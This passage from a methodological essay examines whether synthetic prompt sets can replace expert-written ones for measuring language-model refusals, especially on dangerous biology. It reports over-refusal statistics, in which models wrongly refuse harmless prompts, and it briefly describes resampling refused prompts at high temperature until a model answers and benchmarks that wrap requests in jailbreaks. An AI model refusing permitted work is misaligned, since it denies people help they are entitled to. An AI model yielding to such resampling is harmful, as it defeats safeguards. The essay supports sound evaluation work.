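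Judge models can also refuse to score answers. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that one judge declined a quarter of the items in a test while another declined none. If expert-written biology prompts sound more hazardous than synthetic ones, a cautious judge may return fewer verdicts on the expert set, and the missing verdicts are likely to be for the most sensitive questions. The evaluator should report how many verdicts are missing from each set.

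The model version, access path and system prompt also have to match. A filter may operate on one access path and not on another. When Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on 36 of their prompts, refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 points for the two Anthropic models and by between 26.7 and 86.7 points for the other three models.

Both prompt sets need the same number of runs, the same temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's wording is) and the same way of combining results. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) reran prompts that seven models had refused with randomness turned off, ten times each at a very high temperature. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of these prompts got at least one coherent answer. A model that refuses a prompt 95% of the time will refuse it in all ten runs only about 60% of the time,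 so requiring ten refusals out of ten gives a much lower refusal rate than averaging the runs.

The date matters because developers change their systems without changing the model's name, as happened within weeks to three of the four models in BioTIER's re-run. Mixing the two sets and running them in one session is safest.

A shared scorer may still be more accurate on one set than on the other. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges that scored ordinary answers well did far worse on the unusual answers that attacks on a model produce. Replies to expert and synthetic prompts could cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose a model refuses 60% of each set, with stock phrases on the synthetic prompts and more varied wording on the expert ones. A keyword scorer that catches 95% of the stock refusals but only 55% of the varied ones would report refusal rates of 57% on the synthetic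 set and 33% on the expert set. To detect this, someone has to read a random sample of replies from each set and check the scorer's accuracy on each separately.

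## What a correlation between two prompt sets shows

Evaluators usually check whether a synthetic set can replace an expert one by running both on the same models and correlating the refusal rates. A high correlation means that models that refuse often on one set also tend to refuse often on the other. The two sets may still give very different refusal rates, rank two similarly strict models in a different order, or even test different subjects.

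### Three coefficients and what they miss

Suppose an evaluator plots each model's refusal rate on the expert set (*x*) against its rate on the proxy (*y*). Pearson's *r* measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the average rates on the two sets. Spearman's rho looks only at order. The evaluator ranks the models on each set and takes the difference *d* between each model's two ranks. With *n* models and no ties,

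ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Kendall's tau compares the models two at a time. If *C* pairs come out in the same order on both sets and *D* pairs come out in opposite orders,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

The share of pairs that the sets order differently is therefore (1 − τ)/2. All three coefficients run from −1 to 1.

Two invented proxies for the same expert set show how much these numbers can hide.

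| Model | Expert set | Proxy 1 | Proxy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 47.5% | 67% |
| B | 80% | 40% | 73% |
| C | 73% | 36.5% | 80% |
| D | 67% | 33.5% | 95% |
| E | 46% | 23% | 46% |
| F | 33% | 16.5% | 33% |
| G | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| H | 6% | 3% | 6% |

Proxy 1 halves every rate. The points lie on a straight line and the models stay in the same order, so all three coefficients equal 1. But the proxy is 26 points too low on average, and 47.5 points too low for model A, which refuses 95% of prompts but would appear to refuse fewer than half. None of the coefficients reflects this error, because Pearson's *r* subtracts each set's average and rescales its spread, and the other two use only the order.

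Proxy 2 puts the four most permissive models in the correct order but reverses the order of the four strictest. Across all eight models, it has an *r* of 0.89, a rho of 0.76 and a tau of 0.57. Among the four strictest, models A to D, which a buyer looking for a cautious system would compare, rho and tau are both −1. The overall correlations are still high because 16 of the 28 pairs of models contain one strict and one permissive model, and almost any set of sensitive prompts would order those pairs correctly.

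Pearson's *r* is the least affected by Proxy 2's errors because the gap between strict and permissive models is much larger than the errors among the strict ones. Spearman's rho squares the differences in rank, so one model falling six places lowers it more than six models moving one place each. Kendall's tau counts every reversed pair equally, whether the two models are one point apart or fifty.

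### How many models, and which ones

A correlation from a few models is very uncertain. The usual way to get an interval for Pearson's *r*, which also works roughly for Spearman's rho, is to convert *r* to

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

then go 1.96/√(*n* − 3) either side of *z* and convert both ends back. With ten models, an *r* of 0.90 has a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.98. With 52 models, the number in BioTIER's first tests, it runs from 0.83 to 0.94.

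Even the narrower interval is too optimistic, because this method treats every model as an independent observation. Models from one developer share training data, safety policies and often the same filter. BioTIER's 52 models came from ten developers. If each developer's models all behaved alike, the evaluator would effectively have ten observations, and the correct interval would be 0.62 to 0.98. The effective number is probably between ten and 52. Desai and colleagues account for this by resampling whole families of related models, instead of individual models, when they calculate intervals.

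The correlation also depends on which models are included. Adding a few that refuse almost nothing will usually raise it, since they will rank at the bottom on both sets, but the higher correlation doesn't show whether the proxy can separate the models anyone is choosing between.

### Noise and ceilings

A correlation can also be too low. Every measured refusal rate contains some error from the limited number of prompts, and random error in either set makes them agree less than they should. Psychologists call this attenuation. If *R*ₓ is the share of the variation in measured expert-set rates that reflects real differences between models, and *R*ᵧ is the same share for the proxy, then

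observed *r* ≈ true *r* × √(*R*ₓ × *R*ᵧ)

The effect is small when models' true rates differ a lot. With 398 prompts, the size of BioTIER's "refuse" half, sampling error has a standard deviation of at most 2.5 points. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, *R* is above 0.99 and sampling error barely lowers the correlation.

Correlations are harder to interpret for harmless prompts, because most models answer more than 98% of those in BioTIER. Suppose a panel's true refusal rates average 2%, with a standard deviation of one point. If we treat the prompts as a separate random sample for each model, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on 144 prompts, so *R* is only 0.42. A second set of 144 prompts measuring exactly the same thing would then correlate with the first at about 0.42, so an evaluator could easily reject a perfect proxy. Expanding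 the proxy to 10,000 prompts would raise the correlation to only about 0.64, because the noise in the expert set would remain.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of how training affects refusals, compares a model's rates of unsafe answers and refusals on harmful requests as training proceeds. The two measures agreed closely when the training data changed the model's behaviour enough for both judges to detect. Elsewhere they agreed less closely, which the study attributes to scores near the floor or ceiling rather than a real conflict between the measures.

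The expert set's reliability can be estimated by splitting its prompts at random into two halves and correlating the models' refusal rates on them. Low reliability limits how well any proxy can correlate with the set. If the halves correlate at *r*, the full set's reliability is about 2*r*/(1 + *r*). Halves that correlate at 0.50, for example, imply a reliability of 0.67, so even a perfect, noise-free proxy would be expected to correlate with the full set at only √0.67, or about 0.82.

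### Agreement that has nothing to do with the subject

A more serious objection is that refusal rates on two prompt sets can correlate merely because both reflect a model's general tendency to refuse. Cui and colleagues ran 32 models on OR-Bench's toxic prompts and on its hard subset of benign prompts. The Spearman correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89.

A correlation of 0.89 doesn't prove that one prompt set is a good proxy for another. If it did, a set of harmful prompts could stand in for a set of harmless ones. The harmful set could rank models by over-refusal fairly well, but it would contain no harmless prompts, so it couldn't show which ones a model wrongly refuses.

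Cui and colleagues also found that changes to a single model tend to move its refusal rates for toxic and benign prompts in the same direction. When they added a system prompt telling models to be helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more of the toxic prompts and 55% more of the benign ones. The trade-off was better for Mistral Large, which refused about 20% more of the toxic prompts and 10% more of the benign ones. Most of the jailbreak defences they tried also increased both rates.

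Partial correlation estimates how much agreement is left once a third measure has accounted for its share. If the proxy and the expert set correlate at *r*ₚₑ, and they correlate with general refusal tendency at *r*ₚ₉ and *r*ₑ₉, the partial correlation is

(*r*ₚₑ − *r*ₚ₉ × *r*ₑ₉) / √[(1 − *r*ₚ₉²)(1 − *r*ₑ₉²)]

Suppose the proxy and the expert set correlate at 0.90, and each correlates at 0.89 with refusals on some unrelated sensitive subject. What remains is

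(0.90 − 0.89²) / (1 − 0.89²) = 0.108 / 0.208 ≈ 0.52

This is much lower than 0.90 and less certain. With 32 independent models, its 95% interval would be about 0.20 to 0.74. It is also very sensitive to the original correlation between the proxy and the expert set. If that were 0.80 instead of 0.90, the remaining correlation would be only 0.04, and if it were 0.95, the remaining correlation would be 0.76.

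Some agreement between prompt sets holds up by this standard. Cui and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.991 between refusals on their toxic set and on AdvBench. If refusals on AdvBench also correlated at 0.89 with refusals of benign prompts, as those on the toxic set do, the partial correlation controlling for benign refusals would be about 0.96. The agreement between the two sets therefore seems to reflect much more than a general tendency to refuse, which is expected because both consist of general harmful requests.

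Partial correlation can make the proxy look better than it is if the evaluator's measure of the general tendency to refuse is poor, because some of that tendency stays in the result. It can also make the proxy look worse than it is, because a cautious model refuses dangerous biology prompts partly out of general caution, and the expert set is supposed to measure the effect of that caution.

Two prompt sets that agree because both measure general caution may still be useful for ranking models. BioTIER suggests that general caution explains much of the difference among models within biology, where one dimension accounted for 61% of the variation. But the agreement no longer holds when a developer changes only its biology safeguards. A proxy that mostly measures general caution could miss a change like the one in Gemini 3.1 Pro between BioTIER's two runs.

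A good comparison therefore includes a control set on an unrelated sensitive subject, such as burglary, to check whether it predicts the expert results as well as the synthetic prompts about biology do. The same scorer should grade all three sets, because a shared scoring method can also create agreement. Desai and colleagues found that whether two benchmarks both used a judge model was a better predictor of how similarly they ranked models than whether both were meant to measure the same concept.

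### Whether the two errors still go together

The 0.89 correlation comes from models released in 2023 and 2024, and it may overstate the problem even for them. Its benign prompts are the hard subset, whose labels are disputed. If Zhou and colleagues are right that more than a third of those prompts are harmful, the 0.89 partly reflects a correlation between two sets of harmful prompts.

Later studies mostly find a weaker link. Al Hasan and Biswas compared over-refusal with harmful compliance across 21 open-weight models and found a Pearson correlation of −0.032. If models differed only in caution, the correlation would be strongly negative, because more cautious models would refuse more harmless prompts and comply with fewer harmful ones.

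There are reasons not to rely on this number. Al Hasan and Biswas count safe answers separately from refusals, so a model can have low harmful compliance on toxic prompts without refusing any. Several models had almost no harmful compliance, which leaves little variation to correlate. The two judge models also agreed poorly about harmful compliance, which would push any correlation towards zero. Many of the models tested are about as old as those in OR-Bench.

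The individual results are more convincing than the correlation. On OR-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.80% of benign prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of toxic ones. Airavata, a model built for Indian languages, did worse on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%, so the two models must differ in more than how cautious they are.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, mostly written by GPT-4.1, plus a benign rewrite of each. The rank correlation between ethical violations and over-refusal was −0.099, close to zero, but the two were strongly linked within the Claude and Gemini families.

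One plausible explanation is that models from different families differ both in how well they recognise harmful instructions and in how cautious they are, whereas versions from one developer differ more in caution. The panel includes models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters, and some of those may have violated medical ethics without recognising that the instruction was harmful. Whatever the reason, an evaluator who tested a proxy only on several versions of Claude could find a strong correlation that doesn't hold for other models.

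Desai and colleagues still find a trade-off, but a weaker one. Across their 53 models, the average correlation between refusal benchmarks and over-refusal benchmarks was −0.42. Higher scores mean better behaviour on both kinds of benchmark, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. The correlation was −0.51 for models released before October 2024 and −0.30 for later ones. This is consistent with models gradually getting better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, but with only 27 older and 26 newer models, the change could be due to chance.

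### Measuring whether a model can tell the difference

RefusalBench, a biology benchmark from Weidener and colleagues, allows a more direct test on recent models. (An unrelated benchmark of the same name, from October 2025, tests whether models decline questions that their source documents can't answer.) Each of the biology benchmark's 47 matched triples keeps the protein-design task the same and varies the target: a benign human protein, a protein from a dangerous or high-priority pathogen, or a protein from the most tightly controlled group, which includes toxins. A model that refuses one version and answers another is presumably reacting to the target.

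Weidener and colleagues summarise each model with Youden's *J*, a statistic that was first used to rate medical tests:

*J* = refusal rate on dangerous prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts

*J* is 1 for a model that refuses every dangerous prompt and no benign one, and 0 for a model that refuses both kinds at the same rate, whatever that rate is. The main version of *J* treats the most tightly controlled tier, which the benchmark calls "dual-use", as dangerous. A second version replaces that tier with 15 separate prompts that ask outright for something harmful.

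| Model | Refused, benign | Refused, dual-use | *J*, main version | *J*, with the 15 harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |

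Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate of the 19 models but refused prompts at nearly the same rate in every tier. Within the Claude Opus family, the refusal rate on benign prompts changed while the rate on dual-use prompts did not. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign prompts as Opus 4.5 but no more dual-use ones, because Opus 4.5 already refused them all. On the benchmark's online leaderboard, the later Opus 4.8 refuses fewer benign prompts than Opus 4.7, at 57%, and still refuses 100% of dual-use ones, though two of the three judge models had changed by then.

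Across the whole panel, though, the rank correlation between refusing benign and refusing dual-use prompts, calculated from the published rates, is 0.88, almost the same as OR-Bench's figure for much older models. Nearly all of this comes from the gap between strict and permissive models. Among the seven models that refused more than 40% of prompts overall, the correlation is about 0.10, partly because four of them refused every dual-use prompt and so tie for first place. An evaluator who saw only the 0.88 could not tell that the two rates are so weakly related among the strictest models.

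*J* is a harder test of a proxy than a refusal rate is. If a synthetic set and an expert set agree only because both measure general caution, much of that agreement should disappear when the evaluator subtracts the refusal rate on safe requests from the rate on dangerous ones. A proxy that ranks models by *J* much as the expert set does is probably measuring, at least partly, how well models distinguish safe requests from dangerous ones.

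*J* combines the sampling errors of two rates, so with 47 prompts in each tier it could be off by as much as 0.2 either way, even with every prompt run several times. It also depends heavily on which prompts count as dangerous. The two versions of *J* in RefusalBench have a rank correlation of only about 0.64. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores poorly on the main version and very well on the other, because it refused blatant requests but answered most of the dual-use ones at least in part. The main version treats refusing dual-use prompts as correct even though they have a legitimate research purpose, and the experts behind BioSecBench-Refusal would often disagree with that.

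*J* also gives a missed danger and a wrongly refused question equal weight. An evaluator who cares much more about one of them should look at the two rates separately.

### Thresholds from other fields

People who evaluate search engines have been comparing cheap and expensive judgements for much longer. Their test collections contain queries, documents and labels for which documents are relevant to each query. Human assessors traditionally provide the labels, and researchers now want to know whether language models can. *NormasTCU* (2026), a paper on a Brazilian Portuguese collection, notes that there is no strict rule for when two rankings of search systems count as equivalent, but follows a convention from the search researcher Ellen Voorhees. Under that convention, two rankings are equivalent for practical purposes if Kendall's tau is at least 0.9, and noticeably different if it is below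 0.8. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) suggests 0.9 as a minimum for replacing human labels with machine ones.

A tau of 0.9 means that the two rankings put 5% of model pairs in opposite orders. With 52 models there are 1,326 pairs, so about 66 could be in the wrong order. With eight models there are only 28 pairs, and reversing two of them would lower tau from 1 to 0.86.

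The convention has some empirical basis. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites Voorhees's observation that rankings based on different human assessors generally correlate above 0.9, so a machine that reaches 0.9 does about as well as a second person. BioTIER has no published figure for agreement between its experts that could set a similar standard. A better standard would come from having a second panel of experts write its own prompts to the same taxonomy, then correlating results from the two sets. If they correlated at only 0.85, it would be unreasonable to demand 0.9 from a synthetic set.

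Another reason not to apply the 0.9 figure directly is that search researchers who swap assessors change only the labels and keep the same queries and documents. A synthetic refusal set changes the questions themselves, so a correlation of 0.9 is probably harder to reach and would mean more if a synthetic set reached it.

Search researchers have also found that a high tau can be misleading. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) re-examined a reported tau of 0.89 between machine and human judgements of 75 systems. Without the 15 weakest systems, tau fell to 0.84. One system scored 0.81 under the machine's labels but only 0.63 under the human ones. Because tau can stay high despite a few large errors like this in a long list, *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (2024) also reports the "maximum drop", the largest number of places that any system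 falls between the two rankings.

Medicine has a related problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict a higher risk of death, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, drugs that suppressed them made patients more likely to die. The correlation across patients did not show that changing the surrogate would change the outcome in the same direction. Researchers therefore also compare many trials to see whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome.

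The equivalent test for a refusal proxy is whether its results change when a safeguard changes. For example, a proxy run on the same dates as BioTIER's two tests should have shown changes of similar size in the same directions. Such a match would be stronger evidence than a correlation across many models at one time, because a model's general caution may stay much the same while its biology safeguards change.

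### What each job requires

To estimate a refusal rate, an evaluator needs the difference in percentage points between each model's scores on the two sets, and the largest difference matters more than the average. A correlation doesn't measure these differences, as Proxy 1 shows. The acceptable error depends on the decision. If a developer has promised to refuse 95% of some class of request, a proxy that is reliably within three points is accurate enough to approve a model that scores 99% on it, but not one that scores 96%.

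The same failure occurs in search evaluation. *Judging the Judges* (2025) compares many sets of machine-made relevance labels. Most sets ranked the search systems much as human labels did, with correlations generally above 0.85, but their average labels differed, so some made every system look better than it was.

A proxy meant for ranking has to correctly order the models that someone would actually choose between. The evaluator should calculate tau for those models alone and report the largest fall in rank. The evaluator should also ignore pairs that the expert set itself can't separate, because it would be unfair to penalize a proxy for reversing models as close as GPT-5 and o3 were in BioTIER. On 398 prompts, two models that refuse about 73% would have to differ by roughly six percentage points for the gap to clearly exceed sampling error, or somewhat less in practice because both get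 the same prompts.

Similarly good systems can be hard to rank even when the differences between them are real. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports that language-model judges had trouble ranking a group of strong search systems, although human labels showed statistically significant differences between every pair. It may be similarly hard to rank the strictest models with refusal proxies, because the general tendency to refuse is least informative for those models.

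Finding the topics that a model gets wrong demands the most from a proxy. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the toxin questions and 30% of the virus questions in an expert set, but 30% and 90% in the proxy. If each set has equal numbers of both, the overall refusal rate is 60% on both sets. If the rates were swapped this way for every model, the overall rates would correlate perfectly, but a developer relying on the proxy would still repair the wrong safeguard.

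Refusal rates can differ greatly between topics, and the pattern varies by model. In RefusalBench, GPT-5.5 refused 97% of the prompts about writing scripts to analyse biological data but only 57% of those about predicting protein structures. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused just under half of the scripting prompts and at least 70% of those in most of the design categories. Across individual prompts, DeepSeek R1's refusals correlated negatively with those of all four Claude models tested. A synthetic set used to measure these differences has to match the expert set's refusal rate on each topic, and each topic needs enough expert prompts for a meaningful comparison.

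Measuring agreement on individual prompts requires synthetic prompts that each match a particular expert prompt. The evaluator can then count how often a model refuses one prompt in a matched pair and answers the other. Some mismatches will be due to chance. A model that refuses a prompt half the time will produce a mismatch in half of all pairs of runs on that same prompt. The evaluator should therefore compare the mismatch rate for matched pairs with the rate for the same expert prompt run twice.

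## What comparisons of prompt sets have found

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) compared two human-written reading tests with new versions that a language model wrote to the same guidelines, running the same models on both. Reviewers liked the generated questions, but models scored quite differently on them than on the originals.

### Two regenerated reading tests

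DROP contains questions that require counting, adding or comparing numbers in a passage. CondaQA contains questions about what follows from a negated statement. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions, but not his guitar or car, and the question is whether he could use the guitar afterwards. CondaQA repeats each question with edited versions of its passage, such as one in which the guitar burns too, so a model that relies on superficial clues will usually get at least one version wrong.

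Gill and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the original passages and asked for new questions and edits. The instructions for human workers gave poor results, so the researchers wrote new ones over several rounds. In the final method, the model generated eight questions per passage and automatic filters picked the first acceptable one. One of the researchers then checked about 100 questions from each dataset and judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. The final DROP method had scored 100% on the 16 questions used to develop it, so that small check had overstated its quality.

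Sixteen language researchers also compared generated questions with the originals. For CondaQA, they rated 64.5% of the generated questions and 58.1% of the human-written ones valid. For DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. Gill and colleagues think the generated material did well because it was simpler and followed the guidelines more literally.

The models' scores were less encouraging. The DROP figures below are scores out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answer. The CondaQA figures are the share of questions that a model answered correctly for all four versions of the passage.

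| Model | DROP, human | DROP, generated | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 37.2% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 39.5% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 51.2% | 36.4% |

All five models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated DROP questions, and their ranking stayed the same. On the generated CondaQA questions, Llama fell from first place to last. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions but gained less on CondaQA than o3-mini or GPT-4o did, so a model answering its own questions doesn't fully explain why the new ones were easier.

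Gill and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests can't reliably replace human-written ones even for comparing models. The evidence is thin. The CondaQA percentages are consistent with only 43 or 44 questions per version, so the sampling error is about 15 points either way, and a handful of questions could account for much of Llama's fall. But it would have been hard to predict that only one of the generated tests would keep the models in the same order, because both had passed through similar filters and reviewers had approved both.

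The generated tests also needed people to check them, because some questions were ambiguous. Gill and colleagues paid 59 workers a total of $1,744 for 1,242 answers and kept only the questions on which at least two of three workers agreed.

### Questions generated from documents

A larger study was more favourable to synthetic questions. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, split documents into sections and had a model list the topics in each section and write one difficult question per topic. They compared the results with human-written questions from 12 existing datasets. When they pooled questions from several generating models, the Spearman rank correlation between models' scores on the two kinds of question was 0.91 and the Pearson correlation was 0.74. The generated questions therefore ranked the models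 well but predicted their accuracy less exactly. Models scored slightly higher on the generated questions, as in Gill and colleagues' study.

The comparison probably makes the synthetic questions look better than they are. A language model reworded the human questions in 11 of the 12 datasets so that they made sense without the original passage, and wrote the wrong answers for the multiple-choice versions. Majurski and Matuszek checked that this didn't change the questions too much, but it must have made the two sets more alike in style. They also tested models of very different sizes, which are easier to rank than models of similar ability.

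van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested systems that search a collection of documents and pass what they find to a language model, which writes the answer. They had GPT-4o write 100 questions for each of four document collections and compared the results with roughly the same number of human questions. Two of the collections came from a software company, with questions that people had really asked.

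One experiment kept the language model fixed and varied the search settings, such as whether the system retrieved one, five or ten pieces of text. The settings ranked mostly alike on the human and synthetic questions. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.84 when answers were scored by BLEU, a measure of word overlap, and 0.67 by two other measures of similarity to the correct answer. A second experiment kept the search settings fixed and varied the language model. The models ranked substantially differently on the two sets of questions, and for some collections and measures the rankings were partly reversed.

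These values of tau are rough. The first experiment compared only four settings, or six pairs, so reversing one pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. Still, it makes sense that the settings were easier to rank than the language models, because retrieving more text generally helped, whoever wrote the questions. Differences between language models are more varied, and van Elburg and colleagues suspect that the synthetic questions and reference answers favoured some models' writing styles.

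The synthetic questions also did not expose a weakness in the search. For context precision, which measures how well the system ranked relevant text, the average tau was only 0.08 even in the first experiment. GPT-4o wrote each question from a single document, so the best search result was usually enough to answer it. For most collections, systems that retrieved only one piece of text did clearly worse on the human questions, which were often vaguer.

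### What carries over to refusals

Refusal prompts vary in how close they are to the boundary between what a model should answer and what it should refuse, which is roughly comparable to difficulty in reading questions. A synthetic set could have perfect labels and still consist mostly of clear cases. Models would then make fewer mistakes on it than on an expert set, much as they did on the generated DROP questions. Reviewers who only check the labels wouldn't notice, and might even prefer the synthetic prompts because they are clearer.

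A synthetic refusal set can also be too hard, because people who generate over-refusal prompts often keep only those that some model has refused. Evaluators therefore can't correct their results by assuming that every synthetic set is too easy.

Some problems with generated questions matter less for measuring refusals, because there is no reference answer whose style could favour one model. But the style of the prompts could still matter, for example if one developer's filter reacts to a phrase the generator often uses.

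The validity figures don't apply to refusal prompts. Anyone can check a DROP answer by reading the passage, but checking the label on a biology prompt takes specialist knowledge and a policy about what to refuse.

The search experiment suggests that a synthetic refusal set may be better at detecting a change to one system than at ranking systems from different developers, at least when the change affects refusals of all kinds.

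### Five over-refusal sets on the same eight models

An appendix to *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the more useful comparisons of refusal sets. The paper's main contribution is a synthetic set of 16,000 prompts that sound harmful but aren't. One model writes a prompt, a second tries to judge whether it is unsafe, and the first revises it to seem more alarming while staying harmless. A prompt can enter the set only if at least one of four other models refuses it and a further model call confirms that it is benign. For the 1,100 test prompts, human annotators also checked that a safe answer was possible.

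The appendix gives refusal rates for eight models on this test set and four older ones. Zhang and colleagues list XSTest and OKTest as written by people and the other three as written by language models. They used the same judging method throughout.

| Model | XSTest | OKTest | PHTest | OR-Bench | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 17.6% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 23.1% | 84.3% |
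| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.2% | 27.0% | 25.6% | 8.5% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 21.0% | 11.6% | 3.5% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.2% | 14.7% | 10.2% | 5.3% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.6% | 15.7% | 5.8% | 4.3% | 31.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.8% | 12.7% | 6.5% | 2.7% | 22.8% |
| Command R+ | 10.4% | 17.0% | 6.2% | 1.5% | 19.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.2% | 11.7% | 6.3% | 0.7% | 18.3% |

A model's refusal rate can vary widely between prompt sets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 8.5% of the OR-Bench prompts and 58.1% of the FalseReject prompts, although all of them are supposed to be safe to answer. Depending on which set was used, an evaluator could conclude that the model is well adjusted or badly overcautious.

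Much of the gap must come from how the prompts were chosen. Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, most of which are easy for newer models, whereas every FalseReject prompt had already made some model refuse.

Failure rates also depend on how partial answers are scored. Zhang and colleagues' main results include a rate that accepts replies that avoid the risky part of a request but still help. By this measure, the share of FalseReject prompts on which Mistral 7B failed falls from about 18% to 0.5%, and the share for Llama 3.1 405B falls from 44% to 25%.

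The order of the models is more consistent across the sets. The rank correlation, calculated from the table, is 0.83 between XSTest and OR-Bench and 0.93 between OR-Bench and FalseReject, but only 0.24 between XSTest and PHTest. Llama 3.3 70B had the second-highest refusal rate on XSTest, after Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the lowest on PHTest.

Human-written sets also disagree with each other. XSTest and OKTest correlate at 0.57, below the average of 0.65 for pairs of one human-written and one machine-written set. The three machine-written sets agree most closely, with an average correlation of 0.82. One possible reason is that language models tend to produce similar prompts. Another reason is that Zhang and colleagues used existing datasets, including OR-Bench, to build their own.

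Eight models are too few to establish any of these differences. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.83 runs from about 0.30 to 0.97. Agreement between the sets also looks stronger because two of the models, both from the Claude 3.5 family, refused far more than the rest on most of the sets.

### XSTest and OR-Bench on more models

Al Hasan and Biswas provide a larger comparison of a human-written and a machine-written set. Their results table lists over-refusal rates for 22 open-weight models on XSTest's safe prompts and on the full OR-Bench set. One judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored both. The rank correlation between the two sets of rates is 0.76.

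Models' refusal rates on OR-Bench and XSTest have a Pearson correlation of only 0.21 because of one model, Airavata, which refused 40.7% of OR-Bench prompts but only 1.6% of XSTest prompts. Without Airavata, the Pearson correlation is 0.73 and the rank correlation is 0.84. An evaluator who relied on XSTest alone would have thought Airavata one of the less cautious models in the group, so its result isn't necessarily an error to exclude.

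The XSTest rates in the paper are probably too low. They are all multiples of 1/450, which suggests that Al Hasan and Biswas divided the refusals of safe prompts by all 450 prompts in XSTest, not just the 250 safe ones. If so, the true rates are 1.8 times as high. Llama 3 8B, for example, would have refused 7.6% of the safe prompts instead of 4.2%. Correcting the rates wouldn't affect the correlations, but it would change which set looks harder. Of the 22 models, the number that refused a larger share of XSTest than of OR-Bench would rise from eight to 14.

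In the same table, models' rates of unsafe answers on OR-Bench's toxic prompts and on XSTest's unsafe prompts have a rank correlation of 0.87. However, 11 models, half of the total, gave no unsafe answers on XSTest, so it can't separate them. Six of those 11 gave at least some unsafe answers to OR-Bench's machine-written prompts. These rates depend heavily on which judge scores the answers.

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that findings from one benchmark don't generalise to another. That is right for individual models and for the rates, but too pessimistic about the overall order of the models, which is mostly the same on both sets.

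Desai and colleagues offer further support from 53 models. They tested whether OR-Bench's over-refusal scores correlate more strongly with two other over-refusal benchmarks, XSTest and SGXSTest, than with benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. SGXSTest is a similar set of prompts that people compiled for Singapore. The average absolute correlation was 0.52 to 0.62 higher with the over-refusal benchmarks. Because an average absolute correlation can't be below zero, OR-Bench's average with those two benchmarks must be at least 0.62. The same judge scored all three over-refusal benchmarks.

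### How much of the agreement is general caution

A correlation of 0.76 between XSTest and OR-Bench is encouraging only if an unrelated set would correlate less strongly with them. Al Hasan and Biswas also ran a possible control, BOLD, a set of open-ended prompts taken from Wikipedia text about people and social groups. These prompts are harmless and, unlike those in XSTest and OR-Bench, were not designed to resemble dangerous requests.

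BOLD ranks the models about as XSTest and OR-Bench do. Its rank correlation with XSTest is 0.83, which is higher than OR-Bench's, and with OR-Bench it is 0.87. The partial correlation between XSTest and OR-Bench, after accounting for BOLD, is

(0.76 − 0.83 × 0.87) / √[(1 − 0.83²)(1 − 0.87²)] ≈ 0.14

when calculated from unrounded values. Without Airavata, it is 0.38. With so few models, both results are compatible with anything from no remaining agreement to a fair amount.

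Most of the agreement between XSTest and OR-Bench could come from a general tendency to refuse, because refusal rates on BOLD's Wikipedia text would have ranked the models nearly as well. BOLD isn't a perfect control, though. Some of the smaller models may have declined its prompts because they handle text fragments poorly, and XSTest has questions about social groups, which BOLD also covers.

### Why refusal sets disagree

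Benchmarks of harmful prompts correlate less well with one another, but Desai and colleagues don't take the weak correlations as proof that the benchmarks are bad, because "refusal" can cover several different behaviours. For example, one benchmark wraps its harmful requests in jailbreaks, and another presents them as multiple-choice questions. Many also use their own judge models.

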